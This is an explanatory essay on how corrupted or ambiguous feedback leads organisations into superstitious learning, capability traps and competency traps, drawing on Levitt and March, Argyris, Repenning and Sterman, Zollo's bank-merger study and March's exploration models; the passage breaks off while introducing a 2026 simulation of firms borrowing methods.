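# How corrupted feedback turns organisational learning into self-reinforcing error

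## How does an organisation learn, and how can its feedback be corrupted?

Organisational learning is the process by which a lasting group, such as a firm, hospital or government department, changes what it does in response to its experience. For example, a hospital might rewrite its handover procedure after a run of medication errors, or a retailer might drop a product line that nobody buys. Sociologists, economists and management scholars have studied the process since at least the 1960s. They use the word "learning" neutrally, so an organisation can learn something false. This often happens because nobody looked at the results. It is more puzzling when people look carefully, adjust to what they see, and end up surer of a mistake than when they began.

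Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988), a review of the field, gives a standard account of how organisations learn. They define learning as "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". A routine is any rule, procedure, technology or shared belief that guides what an organisation does and outlasts the people who follow it. They argue that people in organisations mostly act by matching a routine to a situation, with little fresh calculation of consequences. Routines grow out of interpretations of the past more than forecasts of the future, and they change in small steps as results come in. Organisations also steer by targets, which are the levels of performance that separate success from failure. People react far more sharply to the difference between success and failure than to degrees of either. A sales team that signs 99 contracts against a target of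 100 may face an inquiry, while a team that signs 101 gets a bonus, though the two results are practically the same.

### The learning loop in an ordinary company

The loop has five steps. People act, measure a result, judge it against the target, infer what caused it, and change the routine, which shapes the next action. Suppose the managers of a company that leases coffee machines to offices come to believe that large offices make better customers than small ones. In January they send their most experienced salespeople to visit large offices and leave the small ones to a junior team that works by telephone.

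An organisation's own actions can make it harder to learn from the results. If the company also cuts its prices in January and prints a new brochure, it can't separate the effects of the three changes by looking at total sales. Levitt and March add that an organisation that makes many small changes in quick succession keeps altering the situation before anyone has understood it, so it probably drifts at random. Actions also limit what an organisation can observe. When the company telephones a small office, its managers don't learn what a visit would have won.

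The company then measures its results with software that counts signed contracts but doesn't record why an office refused or how many customers cancelled in the second year. Organisations leave much of their experience unrecorded simply because recording it costs money. Sometimes they have the figures and ignore them, as when a firm never compares the return it projected from an investment with the return it got. People can also distort the figures they report to their superiors. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris explained why in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982). Top managers cannot absorb the detail of every local situation, so they rely on abstract numbers that show outputs and omit the processes behind them. Subordinates who expect to be judged unfairly on such numbers may withhold or doctor information.

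The managers then set the figure against a target, and the target moves. Researchers commonly model it as a moving average of past results. In a simple version,

new target = old target + a × (latest result − old target),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how fast the target adapts. If a is close to 1, the target is always roughly last quarter's result, and a company whose sales merely fluctuate around a steady level will "succeed" about as often as a tossed coin lands heads. Now let a be 0.05, and suppose the company starts with a target of 60 contracts a quarter and regularly signs about 100. After two years the target will still be below 75. Every quarter will have counted as a success, and would have done so under a noticeably worse sales policy. Either way, the verdict carries little information about the routine.

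If the quarter does count as a success, someone still has to explain why. Levitt and March, drawing on the psychology of judgment, note that individuals are poor statisticians who pay too little attention to sample size and assume that big effects must have big causes. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Donald Schön give the example of managers who credit a new policy with a rise in profits that came from a better market, an error known as superstitious learning. People's interests also bias their explanations. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their opponents do the reverse. Advocates of a policy tend to read its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. At the coffee company, advocates of the focus on large offices would take good sales figures as support for it and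 bad ones as a reason to pursue it further.

Good field evidence shows that people can distort results even after an organisation has measured them well. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) studied 239 store managers at a chain of food and beverage shops. The firm ranked the managers every quarter, paid bonuses by rank, and gave each manager the complete ranking, which they then discussed with a superior. The researchers offered managers about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the next ranking they would land in. Compared with a statistical forecast from past rankings, 48% of the managers predicted too high and 21% too low. Managers with long experience were overconfident about as often as the rest, so years of accurate feedback had not corrected the problem. The researchers also asked managers to recall their rank in an earlier quarter,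 which they had learned roughly two months before. Top performers remembered it well, but those below the top made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour, and the managers with the most flattering memories were especially likely to make overconfident predictions. The study shows that people can keep a flattering belief despite clear, frequent measurement with good rewards attached. However, it concerns individuals judging themselves, which is some way from a company judging a policy, and the overconfident managers ran their stores no worse than the others.

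In the last step, the organisation turns the inference into a routine. The coffee company writes "experienced staff visit offices with more than 200 employees" into its sales manual and trains new recruits to follow it. Levitt and March observe that routines make the lessons of history available to newcomers without the history. A recruit who joins three years later will find the rule but no record of the price cut that coincided with it. With practice, staff get better at whatever the rule prescribes, which can make a better alternative look worse than it is (a competency trap).

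Despite these problems, Levitt and March defend learning from experience. They argue that it should be compared with the other ways organisations decide what to do, which also produce mistakes: deliberate calculation, bargaining between factions, and selection, in which badly run organisations die and others replace them. Learning also often works. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s found that the direct labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly the cost of the first multiplied by n to the power −k, where k is a positive constant. If k is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour cost by about a fifth. The same curve fits many other products reasonably well. Labour hours are easy to count, they accumulate quickly, and a manager's opinion of the production method does little to alter the count. The coffee company's evidence about large and small offices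 has none of these advantages.

### Noise and corrupted feedback

Corrupted feedback is information about results that is wrong in a systematic direction, so collecting more of it does not remove the error. Random noise pushes a figure up as often as down, so averaging over many observations removes most of it. If each of n independent observations has a systematic error b and random scatter with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of their average is b² + σ²/n. As n grows, σ²/n shrinks towards zero, but b² stays the same.

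*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India, from May to September 2021, with figures from the country's vaccination portal. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, did not use probability sampling. The smaller was a designed survey with a median sample of 2,700. Both overstated the share of adults who had received a first dose, by an average of 37% in the large survey and 14% in the small one. A true random sample of 25,000 would usually have a margin of error of around 0.6 percentage points, so someone who looked only at sample size would have put more trust in the less accurate survey.

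Noise is also harmful, because a company sees only four quarterly results a year and may react to each of them. Averaging results over a longer period is a known and fairly easy remedy. But averaging corrupted feedback makes matters worse, because people grow more confident in a figure whose error has not changed.

### When an error feeds itself

Corruption alone does not make an error grow. The Indian survey overstated vaccination, but its published estimates had no obvious way of changing who answered the next round. A self-reinforcing error is a mistaken belief that leads to actions whose observed results make the belief look more correct. It needs three conditions together:

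1. The feedback depends on what the organisation itself believes or does.
2. That dependence favours the belief.
3. No independent check arrives in time.

The coffee company meets the first two. Suppose that a visit from an experienced salesperson wins a contract in 30% of offices, whatever their size, and a telephone call from a junior wins one in 10%. Large and small offices are then equally good prospects. But large offices get the visits and small ones get the calls, so the managers see success rates of 30% for large offices and 10% for small ones. A sceptic could attribute the gap to luck after fifty attempts of each kind, but not after five thousand. Every entry in the sales records is accurate, and the managers grow more confident each quarter, although the gap comes from their own staffing decision and the records can't show whether office size matters.

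The second condition matters because feedback can depend on a belief and still count against it. If the managers had believed that large offices were especially likely to cancel, they might have given those customers extra care. Fewer of them would have cancelled, and the belief would have looked less true.

An independent check is a test whose mistakes have different causes from the mistakes in the work it tests. The company could pick a hundred small offices at random and send its best people to them. A competitor's success with small offices might also serve as a check, if the managers took notice. "In time" means before the error has become too expensive to correct, for instance because the company has closed its small-office branch and let the staff go.

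Argyris describes a loop of this kind within management. Senior managers who trust employees only as far as they can monitor them tighten their control. Lower-level managers become more fearful and defensive, and some try to use the information system against their superiors. To senior managers, this behaviour would look like proof that they were right to distrust their employees. They have little other evidence, because the detailed local knowledge that might correct them stays with the people they distrust. Argyris inferred this tendency from his work with organisations, so his account shows how the loop could run but not how often it does.

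### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Ordinary error correction does not break such loops, partly because it leaves the organisation's framework unchanged. Argyris and Schön popularised the distinction between single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects its actions within a framework it takes as given, and double-loop learning, in which it revises the framework. Argyris's example of single-loop learning is a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which turns the heating on and off. Double-loop learning would mean reconsidering the setting. He thought that management information systems, quality controls and audits overwhelmingly serve single-loop learning.

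*What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* distinguishes single-loop from double-loop learning by whether values and norms change, though summaries often place "assumptions" in the second loop. Under the paper's definition, single-loop learning may change a strategy and even the assumptions beneath it, provided that the organisation's idea of good performance stays the same. The coffee company could therefore discover its mistake about small offices without double-loop learning. It would need double-loop learning to ask whether signed contracts are the right goal when half of the new customers might leave within two years.

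Questions about how to meet a goal can lead to questions about the goal itself. Argyris and Schön describe a chemical firm that set up a research division to grow. The division invented products that did not fit the firm's existing business, and exploiting them would have required new markets, new methods and less predictable operations. The managers valued predictability as much as growth, so making the division more efficient only intensified the conflict. They had to decide which norm to put first or confine research to the existing business, which would have been a single-loop solution. Argyris also describes a newspaper whose feuding top managers insisted on a tighter financial information system. A year later, some errors had gone, but the harder ones, which came from the managers' rivalry, remained. The new figures hid them and made them harder to tackle.

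Double-loop learning does not guarantee improvement. Argyris and Schön say that a change of values may be undesirable, and people who use corrupted feedback to reconsider their goals can change them for the worse.

### Feedback that passes through an AI system

AI-mediated feedback is information about results that an AI system produces, selects, grades or summarises before people act on it. At the coffee company, a language model might score every recorded sales call out of ten, and supervisors might coach the staff with the lowest scores. This model does part of the judging step. Another might summarise a month of customer reviews in half a page for the Monday meeting. That model is part of measurement, because it determines which complaints the managers hear about.

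Neither arrangement necessarily corrupts feedback. Supervisors grade calls unevenly too, and a tired assistant's summary may omit more than a model's. The direction of the errors matters, and so does whether anything outside the system can expose them. Suppose the model gives high scores for a warm manner that has no effect on sales. The staff learn to sound warm, average scores rise, and the supervisors conclude that their coaching works. If someone at the company compared the scores with later contract renewals, they would discover the mistake.

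## How can an organisation feel it is learning while drawing false lessons?

The supervisors who coached their staff to sound warm would have felt that they were learning, because they changed something, saw a score go up, and did more of it. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning, in which the sense of having learned is strong but the supposed link between actions and outcomes is wrong. That feeling does harm because people who think they have the answer are less likely to test it than people who know they are guessing.

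### From pigeons to companies

The idea goes back to an experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner described in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock moved a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the birds developed a clear ritual. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

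Skinner attributed the rituals to a feedback loop. A bird happens to be turning when the food arrives, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the food next arrives. One bird began hopping sideways, and after Skinner stopped the timed feeding, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped. When he resumed the feeding after another such break, the bird began walking about the cage and never went back to hopping.

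Skinner's pigeons may not have learned their rituals by accident, as he thought. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed four pigeons every 15 seconds over 20 daily sessions and systematically recorded their behaviour. All four behaved almost identically, often circling away from the hopper just after it closed, then moving along the wall that held it, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. Rituals learned by accident should have differed much more from bird to bird. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding probably triggers movements from pigeons' normal search for food. Similarly, if forty firms in an industry hold the same pointless Monday meeting, imitation is a more likely explanation than forty separate lucky accidents.

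According to Schulz's 2001 review of organisational learning, the term "superstitious learning" probably entered the field through a 1975 book on mathematical models by Charles Lave and James March. In the same year, March and Johan Olsen used it for a break in the learning loop, in which an organisation learns from a response that its own action did not cause. Levitt and March's wider definition also covers an action that had some effect, but not the effect people credit it with. Neither definition depends on the pigeon findings being correct, because this kind of learning can occur wherever success makes people repeat what they were doing.

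### When almost anything succeeds

The danger of drawing false lessons is greatest when success hardly depends on the action taken. Levitt and March note that in very good times, or with a low target, only an exceptionally bad routine will fail. They add that people may be so pleased with a decision that they reinterpret a mediocre result as a good one.

Suppose that during a boom a good sales pitch lets the coffee company meet its quarterly target 98% of the time, and a poor pitch 95% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that the pitch is a good one by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. The company would need 74 successes in a row, more than 18 years of quarterly results, to raise those odds tenfold. A single failure would be far more informative, cutting the odds by a factor of 2.5. But failures are rare in a boom, and staff can easily blame one on bad luck.

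A fast-moving target, which makes success nearly random, has a similar effect. Levitt and March also describe firms that set their targets at the industry average. Some firms will stay above it for years, perhaps because they have better locations, and whatever else they do will look like part of the reason.

Companies promote managers for good results, so the people at the top have mostly known success. Levitt and March argue that part of their confidence that they can control risk is superstitious. If luck alone gave each of a thousand managers an even chance of a good year, about 31 would have five good years in a row.

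### The Pólya urn

A model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, shows how strongly an organisation can commit itself without any evidence. Suppose the coffee company has two equally good sales pitches, red and blue, and both always succeed. Before each campaign, the managers draw a ball at random from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and use the pitch of that colour. Because the campaign succeeds, they put the ball back and add another of the same colour, which makes them more likely to use that pitch again.

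After two campaigns, the chance that both used red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both used blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The pattern holds for any number of campaigns. Take a particular sequence of n campaigns of which k used red. The red draws contribute 1 × 2 × … × k to the numerator of its probability, the blue draws contribute 1 × 2 × … × (n − k), and the denominator is 2 × 3 × … × (n + 1). The order of the colours makes no difference. Multiplying by the number of possible orders gives

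P(k red campaigns out of n) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × [k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = 1/(n + 1).

In the long run, every split of the work from all blue to all red is therefore equally likely. Half of the companies end up with more than three quarters of their work on one pitch, and one in ten with more than 95%. Early accidents largely decide which pitch gets most of the work. The pitch used in the first campaign has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority, and a pitch used in all of the first three has a 94% chance. As Levitt and March observe, the routines an always-successful organisation commits to depend more on early, fairly arbitrary actions than on anything it found out.

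A company that had used red for 90% of its campaigns could truthfully report that red had never failed in hundreds of attempts, but blue had never failed either. A manager who compared success *rates* would see no difference between them, so the urn describes organisations in which success leads to habit, not those that keep and compare good records. The habit is harmless as long as both pitches work, but it harms the company if the market changes and only the neglected pitch still works.

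The urn can also show when this sort of learning works. Let the pitches have different success rates, and add a ball only after a success. The better pitch then takes over eventually, because the ratio of worse balls to better ones shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^−(1 − q/p),

where n is the number of campaigns, p is the better pitch's success rate and q the worse one's. With success rates of 90% and 30%, the ratio halves each time the number of campaigns roughly triples. With rates of 98% and 95%, halving it takes about seven billion times as many campaigns. Simple repetition of what succeeded is a decent way to learn when the choice matters a great deal to the result, and almost useless when it matters a little.

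Constant failure has the opposite effect. During a deep recession, or with an impossibly high target, every routine fails, so people keep dropping one and trying another. In the urn, this is like adding a ball of the *other* colour after each draw. The majority colour is drawn more often, which adds more balls of its rival, and the shares drift back towards half and half. Levitt and March describe organisations in this position as changing routines frequently in a fruitless search for one that works. Their staff still feel that they are learning, because each abandoned routine leaves an apparent lesson ("we tried that and it failed"), even though any other routine would have failed too.

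### How delay hides the cause

In the urn, the choice between routines made no difference. More often an action does affect the result, but people can't work out how. This uncertainty about which action produced an outcome, called causal ambiguity, is hard to design away. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, describe a dilemma. If a firm ties its departments closely together, a problem in one soon becomes visible in the others, but its cause is hard to trace because everyone's adjustments interact. If the firm separates them, for example with stocks of half-finished goods between stages of production, each department can see the effects of its own changes more clearly, but problems stay hidden for longer.

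Delay makes false lessons more likely when an action's benefit appears quickly and its harm appears later. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied this problem in a division of an American carmaker that designed and made electronic components. They distinguish defects, such as a faulty circuit board, from the process problems that cause them, such as a blunt cutting tool. Workers who repair a defective board save one board. If they replace the blunt tool, they prevent the further defects it would cause, but they have to stop the machine to do so.

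A calculation shows how this can mislead a manager. Suppose a crew has 40 hours a week on a production line, spends four of them on maintenance, and makes ten units in each remaining hour. The machinery has ten faults, each of which spoils 1% of output, so the crew produces 36 × 10 × 0.9 = 324 good units a week. Two new faults appear every week, and four hours of maintenance remove two. If the managers demand more output and the crew quietly stops doing maintenance, good output jumps to 360 in the first week. It then falls by eight units a week as faults accumulate, but stays above the old level for five weeks. By week 11 there are 30 faults and good output is down to 280.

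Restoring the old maintenance schedule that week would cut output further, to 252. Output would stay there, because four hours of maintenance only keep pace with new faults. To recover, the crew would have to do more maintenance than before and accept an even bigger drop in the meantime. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap. People meet their targets by neglecting maintenance and learning, the process deteriorates, and they then have even less time to repair it.

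The managers demand more effort and within days see output rise by 11%. They don't see the skipped maintenance, which the crew has good reason to hide. When output falls weeks later, orders, products and staff have probably changed too, and the managers are likely to decide that the workers have slackened off again and need another push. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. People tend to blame individuals more readily than the system they work in, and each round of pressure appears to prove them right. *Superstitious Learning*, The Systems Thinker's plain-language account of the same research, uses the older term in its title for this error.

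Their evidence comes from 64 interviews with 56 people, along with company records and observation of the work. One project manager recalled that when his part of a project fell behind, his boss made him phone in a report every hour. The team soon solved the problem, which convinced the boss that he had been right to step in, although the engineers had already been working around the clock and the calls took up their time. In the factories, senior managers inspected labour productivity daily, so supervisors built up secret stocks of parts to keep every machine busy even when nobody needed the output. The hidden stock delayed the discovery of defects and raised costs, and the poor results brought closer scrutiny. Argyris had inferred a similar spiral of control and evasion between managers and subordinates, and in these interviews people who were part of one describe it themselves.

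The division escaped the trap in manufacturing but not in product development, although the same executive led both attempts. In manufacturing, he set out to reduce the time parts waited between operations. Average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one, and the division saved hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because it no longer needed two planned factories. In product development, he introduced a disciplined new design process with a library of reusable designs. Engineers had to learn the new tools while meeting their old deadlines, and they abandoned much of the method. Managers blamed the engineers for being undisciplined.

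Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to delay. A product took less than a month to make, so factory improvements soon showed results and freed time for more improvements. A new design took over three years, and engineers would have had to keep up the extra work for most of that time before seeing any benefit. This explanation is plausible, but the two programmes also differed in other ways. For example, the engineers' computers were at first too weak for the new design software, and the library of designs was nearly empty when the first project began. Repenning and Sterman developed their explanation from these two cases, so those cases cannot also serve as a test of it. Laboratory experiments give it some separate support. Repenning and Sterman report that participants managing simulated fisheries and forest fires focused on immediate gains and neglected delayed costs, to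 the point of exhausting their fish stocks or letting their own fire-fighting headquarters burn down.

### When nobody can tell success from failure

The people in the product development programme disagreed about how well it had gone. The executive who led it called it a fifty-percent success. The manager in charge thought it had met 80 to 90% of its goals for new design tools and under 20% of its goals for documentation and project management. None of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their work. This is outcome ambiguity, or uncertainty about whether a result was good or bad. It undermines learning at an earlier stage than causal ambiguity does, because people who can't tell whether they succeeded have no reliable result to explain.

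Maurizio Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, argues that people in this position tend to treat the amount of experience they have as evidence of skill. A team that has completed twenty mergers feels it must know how to do them. Zollo calls this a confidence trap, in which confidence grows faster than competence as experience accumulates. By competence he means understanding *why* decisions lead to results, rather than being able to carry them out. He gives Intel's chip factories as an example of the reverse, where managers performed well without claiming to understand why. They were not sure what made their plants so productive, so they copied existing ones exactly, down to the colour of the walls.

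Zollo tested the idea on mergers between American banks. The outcomes of mergers are ambiguous because the acquired bank's results disappear into the buyer's accounts, and nobody can observe how the two banks would have done apart. In 1996 he surveyed the country's 250 largest bank holding companies, of which 164 were eligible and 51 replied. After exclusions, his sample contained 167 acquisitions that 29 banks completed between 1986 and 1995. A senior manager at each bank, usually the head of acquisitions or of integration, rated the bank's past acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". As an outside measure of performance, Zollo used the buyer's stock returns over the three years after each deal, minus the returns on a portfolio of companies of similar size and valuation.

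The managers' ratings had almost no correlation with the returns (0.063, or −0.004 with another way of calculating returns). Zollo then tested whether a bank's opinion of its earlier acquisitions predicted how the next one would turn out, and found that higher opinions predicted lower returns. A bank whose rate of perceived success was one standard deviation above average went on to have returns about 21 percentage points lower over three years, after allowing for differences such as the size of the buyer and the profitability of the target. The number of acquisitions a bank had made did not by itself predict its results.

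The relationship was stronger among more experienced banks. It was weaker among banks that had written down more of what they knew, which Zollo measured by counting tools such as integration manuals, checklists and staffing models. It was also weaker among banks whose past targets had varied more in profitability. In his full model, the estimated effect of perceived past success on the next acquisition's returns is

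−0.14 − 0.18E + 0.19W + 0.14V,

where E is the bank's experience, W its number of written tools and V the variety of its past acquisitions, each in standard deviations from the average. For a bank that is average in all three, the effect is −0.14. With one standard deviation more experience, it more than doubles to −0.32.

Zollo gives reasons to expect both remedies to work. To write a manual, people must pool what they have seen, admit to errors and spell out what they think causes what. Post-mortem reviews may help for the same reason. Varied experience makes it harder to assume that the next case will be like the last. He expects variety to help mainly where causes and outcomes are unclear, and thinks it could hinder learning otherwise.

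He also concludes that a bank one standard deviation above average in written tools escapes the trap altogether. His own estimates support this only for a bank with average experience, for which the effect becomes +0.05. A bank one standard deviation above average in both experience and written tools still has an effect of −0.13. We also can't tell from the number of tools whether they contained correct lessons, or whether better-run banks simply wrote more manuals.

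### How far to trust the bank study

Zollo accepts that regression to the mean might explain part of the negative relationship. An unusually good run is partly luck, so ordinary results tend to follow. But he seems to concede too much. Regression to the mean predicts that banks with good records will do *less* well than before, not that they will do worse than banks with bad records. Suppose banks differ in skill with variance τ², and luck adds variance σ² to each acquisition. If the ratings tracked results, the effect of the average of n past results on the next one would be

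τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

This is never negative, and it rises with n because luck accounts for less of a longer record. But Zollo found a negative effect that grew more negative with experience.

Zollo considers another rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. Managers who think their past mergers went badly may look for improvements, and those with many disappointments have more of them to learn from. This could produce the same pattern without anyone becoming overconfident. Zollo did not measure confidence directly, so his data cannot easily separate complacency among satisfied managers from greater effort among dissatisfied ones.

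The 167 acquisitions are not independent cases, because those made by the same bank share its management, its manuals and often much of the same three-year stretch of stock returns. If half of the unexplained variation were common to a bank's acquisitions, the sample would hold only about as much information as 49 independent cases, and the margins of error on bank-level factors would nearly double. On that rough calculation, the finding about experience would still be statistically significant, but neither of the two remedies would be. Zollo reports that the results did not change substantially when he allowed for differences between the most frequent buyers, which is reassuring but only partly deals with the problem. He also dropped 18 banks with fewer than five acquisitions, so the study applies to regular buyers.

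Managers gave the ratings in 1996, after most of the results were in, so their rating of a 1988 merger may not reflect what anyone believed in 1989. The store managers studied by Huffman and colleagues misremembered their own rankings after about two months, and Zollo's respondents were looking back over as much as a decade.

Stock returns are also a questionable measure of a merger's success, because they reflect everything that happened to the buyer in three years, and a small acquisition hardly moves them. The managers may have been rating something else, such as how smoothly the computer systems merged. The correlation of 0.063 therefore doesn't prove that the managers were wrong. Random noise in the returns would not produce a negative link with past ratings, but investors' optimism might. If investors shared a bank's high opinion of its own acquisitions, they would have overpaid for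 its stock and been disappointed later, even if its mergers were no worse than anyone else's. Zollo's comparison with companies of similar valuation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Zollo cites other acquisition studies that variously link experience to worse results, to better results, and to results that first fall and then rise. In one of them, by Mathew Hayward in 2002, buyers with small losses in their record did better on the next acquisition than buyers with gains, which fits Zollo's account well.

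The figures above come from the working paper. Zollo published the study in 2009 as *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, and its abstract also reports that perceived success predicts worse results, that experience strengthens the effect, and that written knowledge and varied experience weaken it. The working paper emphasised confidence traps, while the published version emphasises rare and complex decisions whose outcomes are hard to assess. The banks in the working paper had made an average of 11 earlier acquisitions, so "rare" is an odd description of their decisions. A firm that makes one large merger in a generation has even less feedback to learn from, but it also has less experience to be overconfident about, and the bank data cannot show which matters more.

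## Why does skill at one method keep out a better one?

The bankers in Zollo's study may have misjudged how their mergers turned out. But an organisation can also get stuck with an inferior method when it measures its results correctly. In this situation, called the competency trap, the organisation has practised the inferior method so much that it gets better results with it than with a superior method it has practised less. It therefore keeps the inferior method, because it treats current performance as a measure of what each method could achieve.

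Levitt and March trace the trap to two kinds of learning that happen at once. People learn which software to use, for example, while also getting better at the software they already use. Practice improves their results, and better results encourage them to use the same program more. This specialisation helps if that program is the best one available, but if a better one exists, practice makes the inferior program seem increasingly worth keeping.

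### A trial that rejects the better method

Suppose the coffee company schedules its repair visits with a spreadsheet and is considering new scheduling software. Each method's monthly saving, in thousands of dollars, is its potential multiplied by the staff's skill at it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The spreadsheet has a potential of 10 and the staff's skill is 0.9, so it saves 10 × 0.9 = 9. The software has a potential of 15, but the staff's skill at it starts at 0.4, so it saves only 6 in the first month. Each month of use adds 0.1 to that skill.

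| Month | Software | Spreadsheet | Running gain or loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 9 | −3 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 9 | +4.5 |

The software matches the spreadsheet in the third month and has made up its accumulated shortfall by the end of the fifth. After a one-month trial, managers would reject it, even though they had recorded both figures correctly. They see only the product of potential and skill, and a saving of 6 could equally come from a poor method, with a potential of 6.7, that the staff already use at a skill of 0.9. Even after four months, the spreadsheet would lead on total savings by 36 to 33. The software's steady monthly improvement is a better clue, but a report that gives only the average would omit it.

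Keeping the spreadsheet is sometimes the right choice. If the company plans to close its repair service in four months, switching would lose money. A manager who expects to change jobs in four months has a similar reason to keep the spreadsheet, although the company would be better off switching. Levinthal and March note that decision makers give less weight to distant returns when turnover is rapid.

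Levitt and March identify conditions that make the trap likelier, and changing the numbers in the example shows why they matter:

- **A small difference in potential.** If the software's potential were 11, it would take twelve months to recover its cost. If it were above 22.5, even unskilled staff would do better with it from the first month.
- **Slow learning within the new method.** If skill grew by 0.05 a month, the software would take nine months to recover its cost.
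- **Fast switching among methods.** Managers who react to every monthly result would drop the software after the first month, when the staff had barely begun to learn it.

Delay also makes switching harder. If the staff perfected their use of the spreadsheet before the company tried the software, the spreadsheet would save 10 a month, and the software would need seven months to catch up.

### Exploration and exploitation

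March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, treats the trap as part of the wider problem of balancing exploration, the search for new methods, with exploitation, the use and refinement of known ones. Organisations need both, but the two compete for the same money and time. Learning from results tends to favour exploitation because its returns are more certain, arrive sooner and appear closer to the people who did the work. A change to a sales script might show results within weeks, while a search for a new market might take years to show any.

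Practice also makes results more consistent, which is a disadvantage when only the best result counts. March modelled a contest among firms whose results vary at random. For example, suppose ordinary firms' results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a well-practised firm's results average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The practised firm beats a single rival about 67% of the time. Beating 100 rivals at once takes an extreme result, which the practised firm hardly ever produces, so it comes first only about once in 1,800 contests. An ordinary firm in its place would come first once in 101.

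March's other model concerns learning inside an organisation. The world consists of 30 facts, each with a value of +1 or −1. Fifty members start with random beliefs, so that on each fact a member may be right, wrong or undecided. The organisation also has an official set of beliefs, called its code, which starts out blank. Two things then happen in each period:

1. Wherever the code contains a belief that a member doesn't share, the member adopts it with probability p₁.
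2. The organisation updates the code from those members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, their view replaces it with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.

Eventually everyone agrees with the code and nothing more changes, even if some of the shared beliefs are false. How much error remains depends on how fast members conform. If p₁ is 0.9, only 0.1% of beliefs that conflict with a settled code survive three periods, compared with 73% if p₁ is 0.1. The code can improve only through members who differ from it, so if they conform too quickly, the organisation has nothing left to learn from. In March's simulations, organisations ended up knowing the most when members conformed slowly and the code changed quickly.

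No individual has an obvious reason to conform slowly, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. In a mixed group, fast learners get most of the benefit from improvements that come mostly from slow learners. Hiring can help where members conform quickly. New recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but their knowledge is less likely to duplicate the code. March also gave each fact a 2% chance of changing each period. Without staff turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while, then fell to the level of chance. When each member had a 10% chance of being replaced each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

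The model assumes that the organisation can tell whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Corrupted feedback undermines this ability. A company that promotes people for lucky results would update its code from the wrong members, so preserving dissent would help less than the model implies.

### The success trap and the failure trap

Levinthal and March describe a success trap, in which exploitation drives out exploration, and a failure trap, in which exploration drives out exploitation. The competency trap is the usual form of the success trap. In the failure trap, constant failure makes a company keep switching methods, so it can abandon one that would have worked with practice. If the coffee company tried five different programs for a month each, all as good as the one in the example, it would save 6 a month, or 30 in total. If it kept any one of them for all five months, it would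 save 45.

Three things drive the failure trap. Most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them, and targets fall more slowly than they rise, so mediocre results keep counting as failures. Finding an exceptionally good new method or lowering the target quickly can break the cycle.

A success trap needs the opposite treatment. Raising the target quickly can end it, because results that once seemed good enough start to look like failures. Levinthal and March add that feedback that exaggerates the value of exploration can also work. Managers with inflated hopes for new software might keep it long enough to master it, when accurate monthly figures would have led them to give up. General advice to experiment more would therefore help a company in a success trap but harm one in a failure trap.

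### Are real competency traps common?

Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar example of a competency trap. The economist Paul David had described the case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. QWERTY therefore survived competition from August Dvorak's 1930s layout, which David considered better. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from retraining typists repaid the cost within ten days.

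The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's tests were poorly controlled and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. They also cited a 1956 US government study in which retraining did not pay.

The argument, like the scheduling example, depends on how much better the new method could be and how long people take to master it. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a single large office could have profited from switching without waiting for anyone else, and it is hard to see why so few did. If retraining did not pay for itself, typists were sensible to keep using QWERTY. Either way, the keyboard is weak evidence that large, costly traps are common. Small traps may be common, since a trap is most likely when the better method is only slightly better, but they are also the hardest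 to detect.

Ford's Model T is clearer evidence that switching from a well-practised method can be expensive. Levinthal and March recount that years of refinement lowered the car's cost, but that the move to the Model A was so difficult that Ford had to shut its factory for a considerable time. The savings on the Model T may still have exceeded the cost of the shutdown, so the shutdown doesn't show that Ford was wrong to specialise.

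### When firms learn from one another

A firm in a competency trap can sometimes escape by borrowing a method from another firm, but only if that firm does something different. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated how quickly borrowing removes such differences. Each of 100 firms makes 48 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on some of the others. A firm changes one decision at a time and keeps the changes that help. It looks to other firms only when no single change would help.

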